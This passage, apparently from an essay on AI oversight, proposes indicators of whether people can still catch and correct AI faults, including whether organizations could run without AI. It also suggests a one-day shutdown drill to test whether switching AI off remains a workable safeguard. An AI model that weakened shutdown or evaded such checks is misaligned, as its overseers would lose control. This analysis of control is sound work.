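| Time to find and fix a fault, divided by the doubling time of the faulty version's use | The ratio rises from year to year |
| Share of repairs that still hold a year later | More faults return, as Waymo's freeway fault did |
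| Time outside testers need to study a model, compared with the time until its replacement | Testers finish after the next model is in use |
| Time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attacks, compared with the time to fix most machines | Attacks regularly come first |
| Labor's share of income, and how long organizations can work without AI | Both fall steadily |

An organization could test the last of these by switching off its AI tools for a day to see which jobs nobody can still do. A hospital that failed this drill would know it could no longer count on shutdown as a safeguard.

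Most of the other measurements need figures that AI companies keep private, especially how many people use each version and for what. IIHS found the same gap with robotaxis, where regulators count crashes but not miles. Ten serious incidents in a month could come from a careful company with a billion users or a reckless one with a million, and readers could not tell which from a public count of incidents.
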